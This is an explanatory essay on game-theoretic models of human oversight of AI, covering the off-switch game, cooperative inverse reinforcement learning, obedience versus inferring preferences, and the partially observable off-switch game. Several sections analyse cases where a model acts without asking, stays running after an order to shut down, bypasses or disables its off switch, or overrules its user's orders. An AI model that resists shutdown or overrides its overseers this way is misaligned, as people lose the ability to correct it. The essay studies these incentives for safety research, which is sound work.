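# When an AI should ask for or accept correction: human–AI cooperation under private information

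## The choice to ask and the choice to correct

Human oversight of an AI agent means that a person can approve, stop or replace actions the agent is about to take. Her attention is limited, so she can't review every action. The agent wastes her time if it asks about every step, but harmful steps get through if it never asks. Researchers often treat this as cooperation between two decision-makers who know different things, in which the agent decides what to ask about and the person decides what to examine and correct.

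Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives an everyday example. A chief executive who cannot read code supervises a coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes software on its own. The agent proposes to rewrite the company's login module so that it can start a new request before finishing the previous one. On inspecting the code, the agent finds a race condition, a fault that appears only when two operations run in an unlucky order. The rewrite would expose this fault, and some users would fail to log in at busy times. The executive cannot discover this beforehand and will see only the failure rate and the complaints. But only she knows whether she would accept some failed logins in return for a faster service.

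Each side therefore has private information. Game theorists call each possible value of this information a *type*. Here, the human's type, θ, is either reliability first or speed first, and the AI's type, ω, is either that the rewrite is sound or that it is defective. Whether the rewrite is a good idea depends on both types.

The agent could also tell the executive about the race condition. However, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) points out that even two parties who want the same thing need common ground before one can interpret the other's message, and an executive who has never heard of session management has little of it. She could still understand "some users will be unable to log in", so a model that includes only whether the agent asked leaves out a good deal. But this simplification shows clearly how much the bare fact of being asked can convey.

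### The sequence of moves

A round begins with a proposal, the action the AI would take if nobody intervened. In Tong's model the proposal does not depend on what the agent privately knows, so the executive learns nothing about the fault from seeing the agent propose a rewrite. The AI then either *acts*, carrying out the proposal, or *asks*, putting the proposal to the human first. If it asks, she can *trust* and let the proposal through, or *oversee*, examining it and deciding what happens. If she oversees and disagrees, she makes a *correction* by stopping or replacing the proposal. Both sides then see the outcome.

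Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, set out the four combinations in a small table, which in these terms looks like this:

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **AI acts** | The proposal goes ahead | The proposal goes ahead |
| **AI asks** | The proposal goes ahead | The human decides |

Three of the four cells have the same outcome. The human can correct only what the AI asks about, so if the AI acts without asking, her willingness to step in makes no difference. Overman and Bayati deliberately rule out overrides because they have in mind settings where forced intervention is too burdensome or not feasible, and they want to isolate what would lead an agent to submit to oversight voluntarily.

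The assumption that a supervisor can correct an agent only if it asks is a strong one, and it does not fit every supervisor, since many people can undo what an agent has done. The 2026 paper *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* instead compares the benefit of asking a question with the benefit of acting first and possibly receiving the user's correction afterwards. That seems the better description for a change that an engineer can reverse in a minute. The stronger assumption suits actions that do damage before anybody can respond.

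The models also differ in timing. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), the human chooses after the AI has decided to wait for her. Overman and Bayati have both sides choose at the same time, because people cannot watch every decision in real time, and Tong follows them. The difference is small because the human's choice takes effect only if the AI asks, so she can make it in advance as a conditional plan ("if it asks, I will look").

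Asking and oversight can each have a cost. The *ask cost*, c_ask, applies whenever the AI asks, even if the human then approves the proposal without examining it. The *oversight cost*, c_ov, applies only when she examines the proposal. Garber and colleagues set both to zero.

### Payoffs, beliefs and the worth of a question

Some invented numbers for the login case will carry the remaining ideas. Let stopping the rewrite be worth 0, and let the rewrite itself be worth the following:

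| | Rewrite is sound | Rewrite is defective |
|---|---|---|
| **She puts reliability first** | +4 | −10 |
| **She puts speed first** | +4 | +1 |

The executive knows her row and the agent knows its column. Let q be the prior probability that the proposal is harmful (here, that the rewrite is defective). Let b be the AI's prior probability that the executive is the type the proposal would harm (here, the type who puts reliability first).

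An *expected payoff* is the average of the possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. If q = 0.2, an executive who puts reliability first expects 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × (−10) = 1.2 from the rewrite. This is more than 0, so on her prior belief alone she should let the rewrite through. The agent has found the fault, so with b = 0.5 it expects 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 1 = −4.5 from going ahead.

Now suppose the agent asks. What should she make of it? *Bayes' rule* says how to revise a probability on new evidence: weigh each possibility by how likely it made the thing one has just observed. Suppose the agent asks about nine in ten defective rewrites and one in ten sound ones. Out of 100 rewrites, 20 are defective and lead to 18 questions, while the 80 sound ones lead to 8. So when a question arrives,

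$$P(\text{defective}\mid\text{ask})=\frac{0.2\times 0.9}{0.2\times 0.9+0.8\times 0.1}=\frac{18}{26}\approx 0.69,$$

and her expected payoff from letting the rewrite through drops from 1.2 to about −5.7. She should stop it, although she still has not understood a line of the code.

If the agent asked about half of all rewrites whatever their quality, her probability would stay at 0.2. A *credible ask* is one that she rightly reads as evidence about the proposal. It requires both that the agent asks more readily about some kinds of proposal than others and that she has a fair idea of the rule it follows. Garber and colleagues describe the AI's decision to wait as a form of implicit communication, worth at most one bit. Silence is also evidence, since only 2 of the 74 rewrites that the agent does not ask about in the example are defective, but she can't act on it in the current round because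 no correction is open to her. When she stops a proposal, the agent in turn learns something about which row of the table it is in.

A question is worth asking when its *value of information* is positive. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) gives the standard formula: the expected value of deciding after the answer, minus the value of deciding without it, minus the burden of asking. Without an answer, the agent that has found the fault but is unsure whom it works for can only go ahead, with an expected value of −4.5. With an honest answer, the rewrite would stop half the time (0) and proceed half the time (+1), for an average of 0.5. The answer is therefore worth 5, minus the burden of asking. If the agent had found the rewrite to be sound, both kinds of executive would want it, so no answer could change the decision and asking would only add a burden.

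*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this weighing to language-model agents with underspecified instructions, comparing the expected gain from a question with the mental effort it demands of the user. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the same idea in the best-known argument that a machine might leave its own off switch alone. The calculation above assumes that the executive simply supplies an answer, but in the login case she first has to work out what the question means. If she assumes it is routine and approves it without scrutiny, the agent gains nothing by asking. The value of asking therefore depends on her rule for responding, just as her best response depends on the agent's rule for asking.

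### When the two sides want the same thing

Tong, like Garber and colleagues, assumes a *shared payoff*, meaning that the human and the AI receive the same number in every outcome, costs included. Dafoe and colleagues call this pure common interest and place it at one end of a range, with mixed motives in the middle and pure conflict at the other end. A shared payoff gives the human and the AI the same aims, but the two can still know different things. In Tong's model, the agent sees what happened to the logins but never sees the score the executive gives that outcome, even though the agent receives the same score.

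When the two sides share a payoff, the *joint optimum* is the pair of rules, one for each side, with the highest expected payoff. In the example, suppose the executive puts reliability first, the agent knows this, and asking and looking each reduce the payoff by 1. Suppose also that each side has two possible rules.

| | She waves questions through | She looks, and stops what the agent asks about |
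|---|---|---|
| **Agent never asks** | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| **Agent asks when it has found a fault** | 1.0 | 2.8 |

The best entry is 2.8. Sound rewrites go ahead and contribute 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, and in the remaining fifth of cases the pair loses 2 instead of 10, which subtracts 0.4. This pair of rules is also an *equilibrium* (short for Nash equilibrium), meaning that neither side gains by changing its own rule alone. The best pair in a shared-payoff game is always an equilibrium, since any gain that one side could make alone would raise the shared payoff above its maximum. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) attributes this result to work from the 1970s.

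The converse is false, as the top left cell of the table shows. If she approves everything, asking only lowers the agent's payoff by 1, and if the agent never asks, it makes no difference how she handles questions. That cell is therefore also an equilibrium, with a payoff of 1.2.

### Three reasons to miss the joint optimum

Each side in the login case follows its own rule, and no one chooses both rules together. A side's rule may differ from its part of the jointly optimal pair for reasons that are easy to confuse with one another.

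One side may misread the other's behaviour. When the agent asks about a defective rewrite, the executive sticks to her prior of 0.2, calculates 1.2 and approves it. This is the *myopic rule*: the human decides on her prior belief and ignores the fact that the AI asked, and the AI does the best it can given that. Garber and colleagues formally define such a human as one who ignores the AI's choice when she makes her own. Dafoe and colleagues describe a parallel case between two human researchers. One is willing to work on either of two problems as long as she has company, while her colleague strictly prefers the first. Because she doesn't know this, she may pick the second, leaving both worse off.

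A pair can also settle on a poor equilibrium without either party being mistaken about anything. In the top left cell, the agent correctly expects the executive to approve whatever it asks about, and she correctly expects no questions. From outside, this may look just like the myopic rule, because in both cases the agent doesn't ask and a bad rewrite goes live. But a myopic executive needs to learn what a question means, whereas a pair stuck in the top left cell must both change their rules, and the agent loses money if it changes first.

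Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, uses a two-by-two game to show that the gap between such an equilibrium and the optimum can be arbitrarily large, even when the players have no conflict of interest. Conventions that work well separately can also be incompatible. In another of the paper's examples, two agents score 1 if they send the same symbol and 0 otherwise. If one pair learns to send 0 and another learns to send 1, both pairs score perfectly, but they score 0 if they swap partners. A coding agent that formed its habits with users who stop at every question may do just as badly with a user who treats questions as a formality.

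The remaining reason is that the two sides' payoffs actually differ. Suppose the agent's developer rewards it for completed tasks. If the executive stops a rewrite, she is relieved but the agent loses its reward, so it may keep quiet even when it understands her perfectly. Dafoe and colleagues illustrate this kind of conflict with Chicken, a game in which two drivers head for each other and each wants the other to swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5. If both drive on, neither gets anything. Talk is much less effective here, because a driver who hears "I am going straight" has a motive to pretend not to have heard. Overman and Bayati's framework can cover such cases because it allows the two sides' rewards to differ.

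A *self-interested rule* maximises a side's own payoff where the two payoffs differ, so the term makes sense only in this last situation. The myopic executive wants exactly what the agent wants but has misread a signal, so changing anyone's incentives won't make her read it correctly.

The AI has to decide when to ask the human and when to accept her correction. Whether it should ask depends on what it knows about the proposal, what it believes about the human, how burdensome a question is, and how she is likely to respond. In these models the two decisions are closely linked, because once the AI has asked, the human decides. A nervous executive may stop a sound rewrite, for example, so an agent has to consider that possibility before asking her.

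## When only the human has private information

Suppose the executive could read code as well as the agent does. She would then learn nothing from being asked, and the only private information would be her knowledge of whether she wants the rewrite. Researchers solved this one-sided case first, and much of the later argument about AI systems and off switches starts from their solution.

This setting grew out of a framework called *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, or CIRL. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers what a person wants from her actions, assuming she behaves as if she were alone. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this into a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but at the start only she knows what it depends on. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) explains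 that the game is called "cooperative" because the human has a reason to behave informatively, since a robot that understands her is more useful to her.

The 2016 paper proves that doing what would be best in isolation is not optimal in these games. For example, in a cooking task from *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the human sometimes does nothing for a turn. This would waste a turn if she were cooking alone, but picking up any ingredient would probably mislead the robot about the recipe. The 2016 paper also shows that one can find the best pair of policies by solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem with a single decision-maker who can't see everything that matters. Later papers often call these games *assistance games*.

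### The off-switch game

The off-switch game is a small assistance game. The AI has a proposal whose worth to the human is U. She knows U but can't simply write it down for the AI, which has only a probability distribution over it. The AI can act or ask, as in the login case, or drop the proposal by switching itself off. If it asks, she either approves the proposal, which yields U, or stops it, which yields 0. Acting without asking stands for any way of bypassing her, including disabling the switch, so an AI that prefers to ask leaves its off switch working.

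The AI gains from asking the human only because she stops bad proposals and lets good ones through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this by comparing her with lightning that may knock out the AI while it waits, with the same probability whether the proposal is good or bad. Waiting would then yield some fraction of E[U], the proposal's expected value, and this can never exceed the better of acting (E[U]) and dropping the proposal (0).

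If she never makes a mistake, asking yields U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, which is to say max(U, 0). Without her answer the AI has to choose before it knows U, and the best it can expect is the larger of E[U] and 0. So the value of asking is

$$V=\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]-\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0).$$

V is never negative. Because max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0. V is positive when the AI thinks the proposal could be either good or bad, and zero only when the AI is sure which it is.

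We can also write V in terms of the expected gain from good proposals, G = E[max(U, 0)], and the expected loss from bad ones, L = E[max(−U, 0)]. Since E[U] = G − L, V is the smaller of G and L. By asking, an AI that would otherwise have acted avoids L, and one that would otherwise have dropped the proposal gains G.

Suppose a proposal has probability q = 0.3 of being harmful, and is worth −150 if it is harmful and +100 if it isn't. The expected gain G is then 70 and the expected loss L is 45. Acting without asking yields 70 − 45 = 25, while asking yields 70 because the human stops every harmful case. The AI should therefore ask as long as asking reduces the payoff by no more than 45.

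The AI has this incentive however confident it is, but the incentive can be very small. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an assistant considers booking an expensive hotel for its user. If the assistant thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with all values equally likely, booking yields 10 on average and asking yields 18. If the range is −10 to 90, the assistant is 90% sure that she wants the room, and booking yields 40 while asking yields 40.5. The theorem still holds, but asking gains only half a unit, which the trouble of interrupting her could outweigh.

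Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated an AI that receives a noisy reading of the customer's preference. The system was most valuable to the customer when the AI was as uncertain as its evidence warranted. Making the AI more uncertain than that strengthened its incentive to ask but reduced the system's value to the customer, and the value fell faster when the AI had more actions to choose from.

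They also note that the game is limited because the AI can learn about U only from her answer. If the AI had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. The game also assumes that she knows everything relevant that the AI knows, an assumption Garber and colleagues drop.

### When she can choose wrongly

Now let the human pick the wrong answer with probability e. She approves the good version of the proposal with probability 1 − e and the harmful version with probability e, so asking yields

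$$0.7(1-e)(100)-0.3e(150)=70-115e.$$

This beats the 25 from acting only when e is below 45/115, or about 0.39. At e = 0.5 her answer is no better than a coin toss, and asking yields 12.5, half as much as acting. More generally, when acting is better than dropping the proposal, asking beats acting when e is below L/(G + L). The same formula gives a threshold for each hotel booking.

| Proposal | Acting yields | Asking yields, if she never errs | Asking beats acting while e is below |
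|---|---|---|---|
| +100 or −150 | 25 | 70 | 39% |
| Hotel, −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| Hotel, −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |

The last row is worrying because an assistant that is 90% sure of itself should stop consulting a user who is wrong one time in fifty.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, generalise this calculation to any belief about U and any pattern of mistakes. They find that five numbers settle the AI's choice: the probability that U is positive, the average of U when it is positive, its average when it is negative, and the probability that she chooses correctly in each of those two cases. (The printed theorem has a slip in its last term, where it uses her probability of being right about bad proposals instead of her probability of being wrong. The proof has the correct version.)

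The supervisor can make two kinds of mistake. Let e₁ be the probability that she stops a good proposal and e₂ the probability that she approves a bad one. In the example, asking yields 70(1 − e₁) − 45e₂. If she approves everything, this is 25, the same as acting, since the bad proposals would have gone ahead anyway. Careless approval can therefore wipe out the benefit of asking, but it can't make asking worse than acting as long as asking doesn't itself reduce the payoff. If she needlessly stops more than about 64% of good proposals, however, the AI does better to act even if she catches every bad one. A nervous supervisor therefore gives the AI a stronger reason to avoid her than an inattentive one does. This is uncomfortable, because it is reasonable to be nervous about an unfamiliar system.

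A constant error rate is crude, since people make fewer mistakes when a lot is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead use a *noisily rational* human, who approves with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)). When U is far from zero she almost always chooses correctly, and near zero she is close to guessing. The parameter β sets how noisy she is. If the AI's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and π(U) is her probability of approving, the value of asking becomes

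$$V=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\,P(\text{she overrides the AI's best guess}).$$

The subtracted term is what the AI would lose if she overrode it at random. The other term offsets this loss and grows with the AI's uncertainty (σ²) and with how strongly her approval responds to the real worth of the proposal (the slope π′). When the AI is certain, σ is zero and the offsetting term vanishes, so any chance of an override counts against asking. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. The car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch.

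Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, criticise earlier models for leaving out how the AI learns the human's preferences. The robot in Wängberg and colleagues' model, for example, never learns them. Benavoli and colleagues also object that this model represents a human who errs as one who minimises her own utility. That choice doesn't change the arithmetic, because with only two answers available, the wrong one is always the worse one. The missing learning is a real gap, and their own model addresses it. The human first sends the AI a set of comparisons, such as which of two amounts of butter she prefers in a risotto. The AI fits a statistical model to them and then acts, drops the proposal or asks the human.

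The conclusions agree with the original ones. An uncertain AI always does best to ask a faultless human, and an AI with no uncertainty never does best to ask a fallible one. If the AI is uncertain and the human is fallible, whether asking is best depends on how uncertain the AI is and how fallible the human is. Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the AI received 30 noisy comparisons and estimated the human's preferences by one of four methods. Three methods tracked uncertainty and led to similar decisions. The fourth kept only the best estimate, and the AI that used it never asked the human.

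They conclude that designers should not rely on models without a measure of uncertainty, and they count standard neural networks among these. But the simulation's result was almost guaranteed, because an AI that treats its estimate as exact expects no benefit from an answer and some harm if the answer is wrong. The finding therefore applies to models that give only point estimates, and it doesn't rule out using a neural network that also reports how unsure it is.

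Inconsistent choices are not always mistakes. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider a person who has to choose between two options she can't compare. She may pick one today and the other tomorrow, and an AI that sees only her choices will take her for an unreliable judge. By the arithmetic above, it will then ask her less often. Developers collect much of the preference data for language models by making people choose one of two answers, so this could happen in practice, though the size of the effect is not yet known.

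### When the answer is not free

If asking has a cost c_ask, the AI should ask only if V exceeds c_ask. In the example, a cost of 10 lowers the highest tolerable error rate from 39% to about 30%, since 70 − 115e − 10 must exceed 25. In the second hotel case, any cost above 0.5 rules out asking, even with a faultless user. Without a cost, an AI that is already certain is at best indifferent between asking and acting, and Benavoli and colleagues note that even a tiny cost makes acting the better choice.

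In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) examine how much of the original result holds under such changes. (An AI is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or switch it off.) They point out that a household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug and rinsing each plate would never do anything unwelcome, but would be practically useless. A robot that serves its owner well will sometimes act while unsure. They think it is unclear whether to call such a robot corrigible, because it acts without asking but still shuts down when told to.

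People find it much harder to judge a long plan than a single step, so the error rate should rise with the length of what they have to approve. A natural remedy is to break the plan into small steps and have the AI ask about each, but the number of questions, and with it the burden of asking, then grows in proportion to the number of steps. A commenter on the post doubts that small steps are even safe, and gives the deliberately silly example of asking somebody to approve individual bits sent over an internet connection. That person would have little to examine in each bit, but could have no idea what the bits add up to.

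Freedman and Gleave's remaining change lets the game run for many rounds. Suppose there are 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other +1. The AI proposes the bad one. The human can only approve it or tell the AI to switch off, and does the latter. The AI correctly concludes that the action is bad. But shutting down would give up 99 rounds in which it might find something better, so it does best to stay on, do nothing this round, and propose the other action in the next. Adding a third answer, "wait", fixes this. The human can then reject an action without ending the game, so an instruction to switch off means that no other action is worth trying.

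In the failures they examine, the AI typically pauses or looks for more information, and rarely goes ahead with what the human has just refused. For this reason, they suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. That seems fair for these games, but whether an AI that keeps running after an order to shut down is harmless depends on what it does next.

### Whether the AI must value an answer

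Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to a well-known result about information. The statistician I. J. Good proved a version of that result in 1967, showing that someone who maximises expected utility and is certain to revise her beliefs by Bayes' rule never expects to do worse by learning something for free before she decides. Neth challenges the comparison by asking whether an AI would meet those conditions.

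An AI might not maximise expected utility. Some decision theories give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and others allow for vague probabilities where evidence is thin. Designers could have good reasons to prefer either kind, since many people are averse to risk and ambiguity. But agents that follow these theories sometimes refuse free information because they give special weight to the danger that it will mislead them. An AI also can't be certain that it will follow Bayes' rule. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and a sufficiently advanced AI would realise that its own updating could go wrong. Neth argues that if the probability of such a failure is above zero, there is some situation in which the AI would maximise expected utility by refusing information.

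These objections have less force in the one-round game. If the human makes no mistakes and her answer is final, asking yields max(U, 0), which is at least as good as acting or dropping the proposal for every possible U. Any decision theory that satisfies this kind of dominance therefore permits asking, however much weight it gives to worst cases. The AI also doesn't have to update on her answer, since she makes the decision. The objections start to matter when her answer can mislead, or when the AI treats it as advice and makes the decision itself. Real assistants are often in both positions.

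Neth's other argument doesn't depend on an unusual decision theory. Suppose the user always knows what she wants, but the assistant sometimes mishears "yes" as "no" or "no" as "yes". A misheard answer has the same effect as a wrong one, so the earlier formula applies. In the second hotel case, with a 2% chance of mishearing, asking yields 40.5 − 41 × 0.02, or about 39.7, so the assistant does better to book the room without asking. Thinking more carefully wouldn't help the user, because the error is in how the assistant hears her answer.

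### Obeying an order or inferring what she wants

In the off-switch game, the AI chooses whether to let the human decide, and if it does, it follows her decision. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study the opposite arrangement, in which the human always gives an order first and the robot decides whether to follow it. In their example, a self-driving car should give up control to a driver who takes over because it is going too fast in the snow, but not to a child who switches on manual mode by accident.

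In the model, the human orders an action at each step. An action's reward is a weighted sum of its features, and the human and robot share this reward. The human knows the weights, which are called her type, θ, but the robot doesn't. She is noisily rational, so she usually orders good actions and occasionally a poor one. A *blindly obedient* robot carries out every order. Another robot instead estimates θ from all her orders so far and takes the best action according to that estimate.

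Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that uses the average of θ under its updated beliefs never does worse, in expectation, than the obedient robot. It does strictly better unless the two behave identically, which happens only if the human never errs. Suppose someone has a fixed preference between filter coffee and espresso, and orders the one she prefers 80% of the time. Of her eleven orders so far, eight were for filter and three, including the latest, were for espresso. If both preferences were equally likely at the start, each order multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4 in favour of the coffee she named. The five surplus orders for filter give odds of 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1, that she prefers it, so the latest order is almost certainly a slip. The obedient robot will always bring the right coffee 80% of the time, whereas the inferring robot's accuracy approaches 100% as it sees more orders.

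The improvement comes with less obedience, because in the long run the inferring robot follows the human's order only when it is right. A human who makes more mistakes can eventually gain more from the robot's inference, but she has to wait longer because her orders are weaker evidence of what she wants.

All of this assumes that the robot has the right model of her. Suppose she actually likes filter coffee in the morning and espresso after lunch, and the robot doesn't record the time of day. It calculates the same odds of 1,024 to 1 and overrules a correct order. Further morning orders will only make it more confident. In the simulations, a robot that lacked some of the features she cared about obeyed less than it should have, and it could end up doing worse than the blindly obedient robot. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to, but it still beat the blindly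 obedient robot and eventually reached the best possible performance. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving the robot too many features rather than too few. This is sound advice, although designers can only add features they have thought of.

The robot may also misjudge how often she errs, and so use the wrong β. A *maximum-likelihood* robot, which picks the θ that makes her orders most probable and ignores any prior belief, still takes the same actions, because a wrong β only rescales its estimate. A wrong β can change what the theoretically optimal robot does, because that robot weighs her orders against its prior. If it thinks she orders nearly at random, it relies almost entirely on the prior. The maximum-likelihood robot is also at least as likely to follow her first order as any other robot that works by inference.

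Milli and colleagues use that willingness to test for a bad model. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether an estimate based on that order alone would have led it to the same action. With a good model, the robot's choice should match the order nearly every time. If it doesn't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this did better than inference without the check when features were missing, and no worse when they weren't.

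Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, finds the same weakness in shutdown commands, giving scenarios in which errors in the programmed reward model remove the AI's incentive to obey. Discussing the 2022 post, Gleave describes an AI convinced that its user loves vanilla ice cream. When she asks for chocolate, the AI may decide that she is biased against admitting to plain tastes. An AI that was still uncertain would have treated the request as evidence about what she likes.

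Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves which orders to follow but should err on the side of obedience for now. The off-switch examples suggest when obedience risks the smaller loss. In the +100 or −150 case, an AI that wrongly judges its user unreliable and acts without her loses up to 45, while one that wrongly trusts a user who is only guessing loses 12.5. In the second hotel case these losses are 0.5 and 20, so booking the room without asking risks less. But that comparison assumes the assistant's 90% confidence is justified, and a feature missing from its model would make that confidence wrong too.

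## When each side knows something the other does not

In the off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant that the AI knows, so a human who makes no mistakes can safely decide for both. A coding agent that has found a race condition, however, knows something relevant that the human does not. Garber and colleagues model such cases with the *partially observable off-switch game*. The state of the world is random, and each side observes some part of it. The moves are the same as in the off-switch game.

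Garber and colleagues assume that both sides share a payoff, that asking doesn't reduce it, that the game lasts a single round, and that the human makes the best choice her knowledge allows. Both sides know how likely each state is and what it is worth. These assumptions remove the reasons for not asking in the one-sided game. Even so, the AI sometimes acts without asking under the best pair of rules.

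### Deleting files

In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. Her AI assistant has code for the job that works on just one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code is worth:

| | Legacy code (for 1.0) | Modern code (for 2.0) |
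|---|---|---|
| **She runs 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **She runs 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the old system, while legacy code on the new system merely fails to delete anything. Not running the code is worth 0.

If the assistant always asks, the user learns nothing about the code from the question, so she decides by the average payoff in her row. On version 1.0 this is (3 − 5)/2 = −1, and she stops the code. On version 2.0 it is (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, and she approves. The code therefore runs only on version 2.0, for an expected payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

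The assistant could instead run legacy code without asking and ask only about modern code, with the user answering as before. Legacy code then runs on both versions, for +3 and −1, and modern code runs only on version 2.0, for +5. The expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The whole improvement comes from the top left cell, where a user who goes by the average of her row would have stopped code that works.

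The assistant has nine possible rules, since it can act, ask or drop the proposal for each kind of code. If the user makes her best reply to each rule, the payoffs are:

| | Acts on modern | Asks about modern | Drops modern |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Acts on legacy** | 0.50 | 1.75 | 0.50 |
| **Asks about legacy** | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| **Drops legacy** | 0 | 1.25 | 0 |

The joint optimum is therefore 1.75. An assistant that asks about everything comes third, behind one that discards all its legacy code and asks about the rest.

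With full information, the pair would run the code only where it works, for a payoff of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. They fall short because the user learns so little from a question. For each column of the payoff table, the assistant can run the code in every row, run it in none, or let the user choose the rows. If it asks about both columns, she can't tell which one applies and has to approve the same rows in each. But legacy code should run only in the top row and modern code only in the bottom row. The assistant does best to ask only about modern code, where a mistake loses 5, and to run legacy code without asking, which loses 1 on version 2.0.

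Under the optimal rule, the user can infer from being asked that the code is modern. On version 1.0, she then expects −5 from approving it instead of −1, and on version 2.0 she expects +5 instead of +2. Her answers stay the same, but she is more sure of them.

In a smaller game from the same paper, the question does change her answer. Each side sees a number, 1 or 2, drawn at random. The proposal is worth 2 if the numbers differ and −1 if they match. If the human knows only her own number, she expects (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 from the proposal in either case, so she would approve it. In one optimal pair of rules, the AI acts when it sees a 1 and asks when it sees a 2. A question then means that the AI's number is 2, so she approves if hers is 1 and stops the proposal if hers is also 2. Together they earn 0.75 on average, but they would earn 0.5 if she ignored what the question reveals, which is the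 failure that Tong studies.

### When one side can decide alone

The difficulty disappears if one side's observations are what Garber and colleagues call *redundant*, meaning that they add no information about the state beyond what the other side's observations provide. If the AI's observations are redundant, there is an optimal pair of rules in which it always asks, and if the human's are redundant, there is one in which it never asks.

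The original off-switch game is an example of redundant observations on the AI's side. The new result is more general because neither side has to know the full state, and the better-informed side doesn't have to know exactly what the other has seen. Suppose an assistant has read a blurred scan of a contract, and its user has read the original. She doesn't know which words the scan blurred, and neither of them knows whether the other party to the contract will pay on time. The assistant can still leave the decision to her, as long as asking her has no downside.

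A side can also make its observations redundant by reporting them. Garber and colleagues add a round of *cheap talk*, in which both sides simultaneously send a free message before the AI chooses. If the AI has at least as many possible messages as possible observations, it can report everything it observes, and there is at least one optimal pair of rules under which it always asks. There is also at least one under which the AI never asks if the human can report everything.

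Two messages are enough in the file example. The assistant can tell the user which code it has and let her decide, or she can tell it which version she runs and let it decide. Both arrangements yield the full-information payoff of 2, though the assistant always asks in the first and never asks in the second. A designer therefore can't choose between them on payoff, but one who suspects that the assistant's goals are slightly wrong has a good reason to prefer the first, because it leaves the user in control.

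### A better-informed human, asked less often

Garber and colleagues show that an AI does not always ask more often as the human learns more, although these two extremes suggest it would. They use a variant of the file example with three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +1 | −5 |
| **Version 1.1** | −2 | +3 |
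| **Version 2.0** | +3 | +3 |

At first the user sees only the first digit of her version number. If it is 2, she approves, since both types of code are worth 3. If it is 1, she expects a loss from either type (−0.5 from type A and −1 from type B), so she stops the code. The assistant does best by asking about both types, so the code runs only in the bottom row and the payoff is (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

If she can see the whole version number and the assistant still asks about everything, she stops the code on version 1.0, where the average is −2, and approves it on version 1.1, where the average is +0.5. This raises the payoff to 7/6. Her rule is perfect for type B, since it avoids the −5 and collects both +3s. With type A, however, she stops the code on version 1.0, where it is worth +1, and approves it on version 1.1, where it is worth −2. Over the three type A cells, asking yields −2 + 3 = 1,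 while running the code without asking yields 1 − 2 + 3 = 2. The assistant should therefore stop asking about type A, which raises the payoff to (2 + 6)/6 = 4/3.

Half of the rise from 1 to 4/3 comes from the user's better information, and the other half comes from no longer consulting her about type A. Similarly, if a company gave its supervisors a better dashboard, fewer questions might reach them, and the drop would not indicate a problem.

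Giving the AI less information can also make it ask less. In one example, an assistant offers to fix all the bugs in a programmer's code, at the risk of adding new ones. The programmer knows whether she is a novice or an expert, and the assistant sees how many bugs there are. The six combinations of skill level and bug count are equally likely.

| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
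| **Novice** | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| **Expert** | −4 | −1 | +2 |

An assistant that can tell all three columns apart asks when there are few or some bugs and acts when there are many. When asked, novices approve and experts refuse, so no case has a negative payoff, and the average is (2 + 3 + 4 + 2)/6 = 11/6. If the assistant can't distinguish some bugs from many, it has to treat those two columns alike. Asking in both would avoid the expert's −1 but lose her +2, so it acts in both. Limiting what this assistant can see therefore makes it consult people less, in a third of cases instead of two thirds, and lowers the average payoff to 5/3.

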